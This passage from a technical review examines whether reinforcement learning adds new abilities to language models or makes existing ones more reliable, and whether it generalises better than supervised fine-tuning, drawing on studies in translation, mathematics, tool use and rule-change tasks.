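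Sharpening didn't explain the gains either. In the model trained on other texts, training with a constant reward raised the average probability of the top token by 115%, more than any other method, but didn't improve the translations. Minimum risk training raised it by 104% and gained 6.7 BLEU. Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training doesn't strictly maximise the expected reward. But in their small counterexample it reaches about 0.560 out of a possible 0.5625, so the flaw need not matter much in practice.

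### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference is how much the models still had to learn. Choshen and colleagues ran RL on data their translator had already trained on, and its score rose by 0.42 BLEU. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer did the same, their best method raised the score by 0.56. A side effect such as sharpening could account for a large part of gains this small. For the model that was new to TED talks, the reward carried much more new information, and the gains were up to twelve times as large.

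Two discrepancies remain. The constant reward gained 0.41 BLEU in one study and almost nothing in the other, even with a model that already knew the data. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline to centre the rewards on zero prevented learning altogether, which they took as a sign that the reward wasn't driving the gains. But a baseline clearly improved Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results. The two teams used different training set-ups, and neither identified which difference caused the discrepancies.

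The large gains also don't show that RL found rare translations. Minimum risk training closed about three quarters of the gap between the starting model and SFT without showing the model any references, but BLEU doesn't measure how improbable the new translations were before training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer examined this more directly by counting how often the reference token held each rank before and after RL. With more random sampling, RL moved more reference tokens out of the lowest rank they counted, so large rises in rank are possible. But they made this count with the model that had already been trained on TED talks, and its BLEU with more random sampling was 34.15, slightly below the 34.24 of ordinary REINFORCE.

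### Ways to widen the search

To sample more randomly, developers raise the temperature $\tau$, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At $\tau = 1.2$, the chance of sampling summary C rises from 5% to about 7%. However, more of the samples are also bad. For the model trained on other texts, REINFORCE without a baseline scored 21.58 BLEU at a temperature of 1.2, 22.62 at the normal setting and 23.82 at 0.8. When a model is unfamiliar with the material, extra randomness seems to produce more poor translations than useful new ones.

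Baselines helped more because they allow negative updates. Rescaling the rewards to run from −0.5 to 0.5 gained 0.9 BLEU over ordinary REINFORCE, and subtracting a running average gained 1.9. Lowering a bad token's probability also frees probability for tokens that the model didn't sample. But the update raises their logits in proportion to the probabilities they already have, so a likely token benefits far more than a rare one.

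Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding something new, but computation increases proportionally. Minimum risk training's use of five samples per sentence probably contributed to its lead, although it also weights the samples differently from REINFORCE. Even with more samples, a token that starts with a very low rank can be hard to promote. In Choshen and colleagues' simulation, minimum risk training with 20 samples per step promoted a token initially ranked second but had difficulty promoting one ranked third.

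Another option is to shrink the vocabulary the model chooses from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues cut it from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000. The average gain from RL over four language pairs rose from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU, and RL moved reference tokens up from much lower ranks. However, the small-vocabulary models started out worse and were still worse after RL (23.23 against 25.67 BLEU for German to English), so part of their larger gain may come from having more room to improve.

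Yehudai and colleagues also kept the full vocabulary and replaced the network's final layer with BERT's word representations, which are similar for related words. If two synonyms share a representation, rewarding one also makes the other more likely, so RL can raise the probability of a token it has never sampled. The resulting system scored 1.5 BLEU higher than ordinary RL on average. About 1.1 of that came from a better SFT model, and the rest came from RL, whose gain over SFT rose from 0.2 to 0.65.

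Developers can also add correct answers when the model produces none. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) takes groups of eight answers that all failed and inserts up to four correct ones, generated with help from a reference solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it finish. On that paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made many of the others learnable. Both methods reduce RL's dependence on what the model can already sample by using texts it didn't write, as SFT does.

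*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards based on how probable a model's chain of thought makes the reference answer. Long reference answers, such as proofs, start with a probability near zero. If a better chain of thought raises that probability from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-18}$, a reward equal to the probability hardly changes, but its logarithm rises by 4.6. In the experiments, models trained on the plain probability made no progress on long answers, while those trained on the logarithm did about as well as with SFT. However, the gradient of the logarithmic reward includes an SFT term for the reference answer, and the models almost stopped writing a chain of thought, so on long answers this version of RL had largely become imitation.

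### Recent translation models

Translation systems that use GRPO, such as *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), already draw several samples per sentence and subtract a baseline. The constant-reward test is meaningless under GRPO because identical rewards give every sample an advantage of zero, so the nearest equivalent is a random reward.

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, tested the effect of the KL penalty but did not test a random reward. They applied GRPO to NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, with a reward that scores each translation against its source sentence. Removing the penalty or varying its strength changed the best score by only 0.19 points for Basque and 0.61 for Traditional Chinese, on a scale of 0 to 100. This fits the calculation above, in which the penalty matters less than sampling. However, they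 updated only a small set of added parameters, which may have kept the model near its starting point even without the penalty.

In the smaller of the paper's two models, GRPO improved translation into all 13 languages, but three rounds of SFT on references scored higher for 10 of them. In the larger model, the languages it already translated well tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 languages other than Traditional Chinese). Evidently, room for improvement doesn't lead to large gains if the samples contain few good translations to reinforce. According to the paper's summary, gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. This fits Traditional Chinese, which the model often confused with Simplified Chinese, but not the trend across the other 12.

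Sharpening has also become a practical problem. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports that ordinary GRPO had trouble after SFT because the model's outputs varied too little and the gradients vanished. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained longer on Tibetan, the model's score fell from over 20 to below 2. The sampled translations had begun to receive nearly identical rewards, and dividing by the rewards' tiny standard deviation turned trivial differences into large updates.

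*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared rewards for translation between Tibetan and Chinese and found that the gains depended heavily on which reward was used. Without a reward for staying in the right language, the model often mixed the two languages.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, come closest to testing what happens when the starting model can't produce good outputs. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate languages with very little written material, and rewarded overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt included dictionary entries, example translations and grammar passages, the training reward reached 0.68. Without the dictionary it reached 0.62.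 With none of these aids it levelled off near 0.29 after about 50 steps, close to the untrained model's score. RL reinforced good use of a dictionary but couldn't discover a language's vocabulary by trial and error.

Random rewards have been studied more in mathematics, where Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that their effect depends on the starting model. They used versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 saved at different points in training, before any fine-tuning. The earliest versions barely improved on arithmetic problems even when RL rewarded correct answers. Later versions improved when RL rewarded correct answers, but little with random rewards. Versions from the last stage of that training, which used more carefully selected data, sometimes improved greatly with random rewards.

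In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of a model on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 percentage points for the later version and 0.6 for the earlier one. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, so a single lucky run could make RL look far more effective than it usually was. With correct rewards, models that seemed equally capable could also improve by very different amounts. Two versions that both solved 3.5% of the problems before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

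## Does RL add abilities, or make existing ones more reliable?

Training with random rewards greatly improved one of Mao and colleagues' models. Random rewards contain no information about arithmetic, so the model had presumably only become more reliable at problems it could already solve. The same could be true when RL rewards correct answers. Average accuracy can't settle this, because it rises both when a model learns to solve new problems and when it stops failing at problems it could sometimes solve.

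### Pass@k

To tell the two apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

and its score on a test is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02. After RL, the model solves the first with probability 0.90 and never solves the second.

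| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the RL model is nearly three times as accurate as the base model. From seven attempts on, the base model is ahead because it eventually solves the second problem too. If the base model could never solve the second problem and RL had added that ability, the RL model would have stayed ahead at every $k$.

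In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 128, pass@64 is 0.75. When $k$ equals $n$, a problem with one correct answer counts as much as a problem with 128.

### Yue and colleagues' crossing curves

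Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to RL with verifiable rewards. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each base model with a version that other researchers had trained from it using GRPO, without SFT. The six test sets ranged from school word problems to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Each model had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test set.

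With one attempt, the RL models were ahead, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate at $k = 128$ was about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version's. On AIME, one RL model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind as $k$ grew. Results were similar on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

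The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it at several points during training. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in 1 attempt and in 256 attempts, on the training problems and on unseen problems from the same collection.

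| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, where RL had rewarded every correct answer it sampled. The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues had measured in summaries was part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also improved pass@k, but not to the base model's level.

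The paper's summary states that base models score higher when $k$ is large, but some of its results are exceptions. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on a set of 500 mathematics problems (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The largest difference is six problems, which is weak evidence that RL added anything. On the unseen problems, the six scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, and the base model scored 69.1%. Moderate RL therefore left the range of solvable problems roughly unchanged, and the clearer losses in this experiment came with longer training.

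### Lucky guesses, small tests and the choice of k

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for faulty reasoning, Yue and colleagues read every chain of thought that led to a correct answer on the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of thought. The RL model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one valid chain.

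The AIME analysis excluded problems that the base model could sometimes get right without reasoning. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One of these was too unclear to judge, and the model had valid reasoning for five of the other six. The RL model solved six and had valid reasoning for four. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, since code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

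A small test set makes the comparison noisy. AIME has 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. A test can also be too easy to reveal new abilities. If the base model already solves 96% of the problems with 256 attempts, only the remaining 4% can show whether RL added any.

The choice of $k$ matters even more. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,024 attempts, the limit is 0.3%. So a model that seems unable to solve a problem may just solve it rarely. In the two-problem example, an RL model that solved the second problem once in a thousand attempts would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time, and its curve would look almost the same as if it had lost the ability. With unlimited attempts, the test couldn't distinguish between models, because softmax gives every text some probability,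 so every model would eventually solve every problem.

Some of the RL models' losses at large $k$ may come from an interaction between sharpening and a cut-off in the sampling software. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities total at least 95%, and discards the rest. If the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the software keeps the first two. If RL has sharpened these to 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, it keeps only the first, and the model will never produce the other two, however many attempts it gets.

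A crossing is good evidence that RL made some solutions rarer, but it doesn't show that RL can never make new ones available. Whether RL can do so depends on the training, which several later experiments changed.

### Longer and more varied training

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake its base model. ProRL, a 2025 paper, concluded that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. Its successor, NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes a similar approach in detail. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

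In long runs, a model's answers can become so uniform that GRPO has nothing left to compare. NVIDIA's countermeasures included a sampling temperature of 1.2 and a filter that dropped problems on which all samples succeeded or all failed. NVIDIA also raised the limit on how much one round of updates can increase a token's probability, from the standard 20% to 40%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to about 0.014 instead of about 0.012, and the change mostly helps rare tokens.

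They kept a weak KL penalty but periodically reset its reference model, initially the starting model, to the current one. By the formula given earlier, a first stage of ideal training multiplies each text's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. If the resulting model becomes the new reference, a second stage multiplies the probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. Two stages can therefore move the model as far as a single stage with half the penalty, while keeping it close to its current reference throughout. In one case, a reset restored programming scores after they had dropped sharply.

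Accuracy with one attempt per problem rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming, 25.1 on science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains show that RL can keep improving a small model for a long time, but not whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Part of the large gain on logic puzzles may come from learning to put answers inside special tags, as the puzzles required.

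### Combining known skills

With ordinary mathematics problems, researchers rarely know what a model saw in pretraining, so they can't be sure that a solution is new to it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that change a string of letters. For example, $f$ might reverse the string and $g$ might add an "x" at the end, so that $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is "cbax". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions by next-token training. Then they used RL on problems that combined two functions, rewarding the correct final string.

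The model learned to combine functions, including more at once than it had seen in RL. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% on three-function problems and reached about 15% on four-function problems. Rejection sampling (SFT on the model's own correct answers) brought no such gain. Neither did RL on single functions, which made the model good at those functions but not at combining them.

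If the model had applied each function correctly 90% of the time and passed each result to the next function, it would have solved 73% of three-function problems before RL. Its near-zero score suggests that it knew the functions but couldn't chain them reliably until RL taught it to. In a blog post about the same work, Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks on which the base model already has a decent pass@k and so has little left to learn.

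Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then applied RL with a reward only for the correct final answer. The RL model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Rejection sampling helped early on, but its gains then levelled off. Because the researchers knew the pretraining data and could check every rewriting step, lucky guesses and hidden training examples are much less of a concern than in tests on competition mathematics.

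Training on combined problems also helps larger models on more realistic mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on such pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after RL on separate problems. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that accuracy improved on longer chains, but not that the models were previously unable to solve them.

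Other studies found that training on individual skills is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after RL, but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but RL on individual skills may not carry over to combined tasks. Both results are consistent with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions only when RL included combinations.

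### When RL chose between strategies it had been taught

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which problem-solving methods a model had learned before RL. The task was arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, disguised by symbols whose meanings changed from problem to problem. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model could reason forwards, applying the steps in order, or backwards, undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits the first kind of problem and backward reasoning the second.

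A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned one strategy or both through SFT, on problems with two to five steps. It was then trained with RL, either on problems of the same length or on harder ones with six to nine steps. The table shows percent accuracy on the harder problems.

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
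| SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

Accuracy passed 95% only when SFT had taught both strategies. After SFT, the model taught both chose between them more or less at random, but within about 40 steps RL taught it to match the strategy to the problem. The model taught only forward reasoning did not learn backward reasoning during RL. On problems that asked for the starting number, it scored 10.7% before RL and 11.0% after, close to the 9.1% expected from random guessing.

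RL also improved strategies that a model already had, as long as the RL problems were harder than the SFT ones. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to its strategy. If errors in different steps were independent, its accuracy per step would have risen from about 88% to 99.5%. RL on the shorter problems made the same model slightly worse.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a result on combining skills that they acknowledge is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding. They linked several arithmetic problems so that each used the answer to the one before. RL improved accuracy on chains of three to five problems if SFT had included chains of two. If SFT had included only separate problems, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem on its own.

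A likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues started RL with chains of two functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five parts. Suppose a model correctly passes an answer from one part to the next 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. A two-part chain has one such handover, so a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. A five-part chain has four handovers, so one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Only about one group in 1,250 then contains a success, so the model is almost never rewarded for combining skills.

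*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On problems that chained four string functions, RL without any prior training on combinations stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on combinations, a model scored about 40%, and RL raised this to about 50% with no more than half as much training. Models also need the component skills. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), RL taught models to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt only if they could already use each kind separately. But the two conflicting studies also differed in tasks and model sizes, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't run the direct test, RL on two-part chains without the SFT examples.

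Whether a learned combination counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A sceptic can argue that the starting model already produced correct chains occasionally and RL made them common. This is probably true of the two-function problems, since RL needs some successes to learn from. The argument is less convincing for longer chains that were not in the RL training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests looking at which component skills a model has and what stops it from combining them, not only at whether it ever samples a complete solution. On that view, RL can add a new ability by combining skills the model already has.

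### Tool-using agents

Some questions require a model to chain searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, it has to look up the director first and then use the name in a second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 questions of this kind, with up to five searches per attempt. They trained one version with GRPO and another with SFT on the same 200 problems. The table shows the percentage of questions solved.

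| Attempts ($k$) | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The RL model started slightly behind, then took a lead that widened with more attempts, the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent new capabilities. But the four-point lead comes from only six questions, five that only the RL model solved and one that only the starting model solved. If RL had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

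The study's control shows how much results can vary by chance. It used 100 mathematics problems with no search tool, a task that neither training method had included. The RL model and the starting model each solved three problems that the other missed. The SFT model solved five more than the starting model, though it had been trained only to search.

The difference between RL and SFT on the search questions is harder to attribute to chance. RL solved nine questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed. A split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. The references may partly explain SFT's weaker result. Each was a single scripted solution built from a template, and in 64 attempts per question the SFT model tried an average of only 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. More varied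 references might have harmed the SFT model less.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting. The RL model searched much as the starting model did, but differed more in how it reasoned about the results. On the five newly solved questions, the starting model usually found the first piece of information but failed to use it properly in the second search. If the gain is only reweighting, the starting model could already solve these questions, but too rarely to succeed in 64 attempts. Failing all 64 is compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%.

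### Solutions from a teacher

The clearest gain at large $k$ in Yue and colleagues' study came from imitation. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RL and a version trained by distillation. DeepSeek had made the distilled version by SFT on chains of thought from DeepSeek R1, a larger and much stronger model. It solved clearly more problems than the base model at every $k$, while the RL version's advantage disappeared as $k$ grew.

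This reverses the usual view that models imitate through SFT and find new solutions through RL. But the teacher, R1, had learned to reason partly through RL, so RL in this larger model may have contributed to the solutions it passed on. The comparison shows that distillation can bring new solutions to the student, but not how the teacher acquired them.

A small number of worked solutions can also help RL learn from problems the model rarely or never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those a model could barely solve and those it couldn't solve at all. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the model on those solutions with SFT, then ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. They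 repeated the cycle three times, sampling again at the start of each round. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, and the method was meant to overcome this.

They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the five models left a combined 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts at each. After training, they solved 226 of those but failed 38 that they had solved before.

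The study doesn't show how much of this was due to RL, because Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without RL. Two of the starting models, Qwen3-8B and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek R1, also solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt, which is far below what such models normally achieve. If the software cut off long answers or didn't recognise their format, training may have fixed that instead of teaching new mathematics. Without these two models the average gain is still 8.7 points, so they don't account for the result. Some scores with one attempt also differ between two tables. For example, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on one test in one table and 46.1% in the other.

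### Evidence from frontier models

The models in the main experiments above have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Far stronger systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades or longer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. No reference text contained these proofs, so language models can produce important results that nobody had written down.

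The proofs don't show how much of this came from RL. The companies' models also depend on pretraining and supervised training, and Alpöge guided Claude's approach. To measure RL's contribution, a developer would have to test the model from just before RL on the same problems, with the same tools, guidance and number of attempts.

Developers have published some evidence about RL in earlier models. According to Yue and colleagues, DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, reported a pass@k pattern like theirs, but for only one instruction-tuned model and two tests. In its 2025 work on R1, DeepSeek also described applying RL directly to a base model without SFT first, which makes RL's effect on accuracy easier to see. Neither shows what RL contributed to the systems behind the 2026 proofs.

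Long proofs also make it harder to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% without teaching the model any new kind of step. If every step has to succeed, the chance of completing the proof in one attempt rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. Before RL, the model would need about 26,000 attempts for an even chance of completing the proof at least once. Researchers who allowed 256 attempts would therefore almost certainly count the proof as a new ability, while those who allowed 100,000 would probably count it as an existing ability made more reliable.

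## Does RL generalise where supervised fine-tuning memorises?

Pass@k usually tests a model on the kind of problem it trained on. The remaining argument for RL is that its gains transfer better to new tasks. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models gave this little support, since RL's lead over SFT stayed about the same when they were tested on news articles instead of Reddit posts. The slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises comes from a later experiment with a card game and a navigation task.

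### New rules for familiar tasks

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. Under the changed rule, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one face card. The prompt always stated the rule in force.

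In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets and chooses an action at each step. It learned to turn by compass direction, such as north or southeast, but the changed version of the task required relative turns, such as left or slightly right.

Both tasks have a text version and a version with images, so the researchers could also change how things looked. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

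Chu and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B an initial round of SFT, then continued training it either with more SFT on expert answers or with RL using PPO. An automatic checker supplied the reward. After a wrong answer, the model could read the checker's message and try again, with up to five attempts per hand of cards.

They compared the methods at equal compute. By a standard estimate, training a model with $N$ parameters takes $6N$ operations per token and generating text takes $2N$. If RL generates $\lambda$ tokens for every token it trains on, the costs of training on $D$ tokens are

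$$C_{\text{SFT}} = 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{RL}} = 6ND + 2N\lambda D$$

For the card game they estimated $\lambda$ at 6, which means RL uses three times as much compute per training token as SFT. At equal compute, RL therefore trained on a third as many tokens after the initial SFT. The table shows percentage scores on the changed versions.

| Task | Change | After initial SFT | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
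| Cards, text | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Relative turns | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Relative turns | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

On the unfamiliar versions, RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all. On the familiar versions, SFT did well except with card images, where it scored below RL and none of the settings tried raised its score much above 30%.

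The gains vary widely. In the other cities, the percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 completed routes out of 18. The scores for relative turns count single steps, and a model that gets each step right 45.0% of the time would finish only about one ten-step route in 3,000. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

In the text card game, about 70% of the final gap between the methods came from SFT getting worse and the rest from RL getting better. RL's gain also depended on retries. With the same compute, RL gained 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but 0.48 when it had one.

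With card images, RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while SFT made it worse. The RL reward included a penalty for misreading the cards, so it directly encouraged this improvement, although Chu and colleagues describe it as a by-product of RL's ability to generalise.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to tasks much further from the training task than a changed card rule. They asked whether training on mathematics helps with science, programming and conversation. They first compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with RL transferred better than those trained with SFT. Because published models differ in many other ways, they also trained their own from Qwen3-14B-Base.

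The researchers used the same mathematics problems for both methods. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write chains of thought and kept those that reached the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
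| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) SFT on mathematics improved other reasoning overall, although the programming score fell from 29.7 to 21.9, but it hurt performance on the simpler tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, SFT lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3, while RL scored 70.0.

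Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. This index can mislead when the gain on mathematics is small. They trained a second SFT model on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode off. It scored 45.2 on other reasoning, almost the same as the first model's 45.3 in the table, but its index was 741.5 instead of 68.6 because its gain on mathematics was so small.

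### Lost skill or ignored instructions?

Chu and colleagues' navigation score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. The model may have forgotten how to navigate, or it may only have kept writing "north" when the prompt asked for "left". To check whether the training data were to blame, they retrained the card model on demonstrations that included mistakes and the checker's messages. It still failed under the new rule, so they attributed the memorisation to SFT itself. However, the attempts in those demonstrations varied while the rule stayed the same.

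In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied the rule across training prompts. If every training prompt says that face cards count as 10, a model that ignores this sentence gets just as low a loss as one that uses it. They tested this on GeneralPoints and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned Sokoban with the commands up, down, left and right, and then had to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead.

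SFT on plain answers again failed to generalise. Qwen solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none with renamed commands. When Lin and colleagues gave it prompts with the new commands but scored its answers by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was using the old commands despite the prompt. Llama behaved the same way in both games, but Qwen did so only in Sokoban. In the card game, Qwen adapted to some new rules about a quarter of the time.

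To fix this, the researchers varied the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and defined those words in the prompt. In the card game, they gave the face cards many different values. They also tried adding chains of thought to the demonstrations. The table shows Qwen's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, commands as symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, familiar | Cards, face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
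|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, plain answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, chains of thought | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, chains of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

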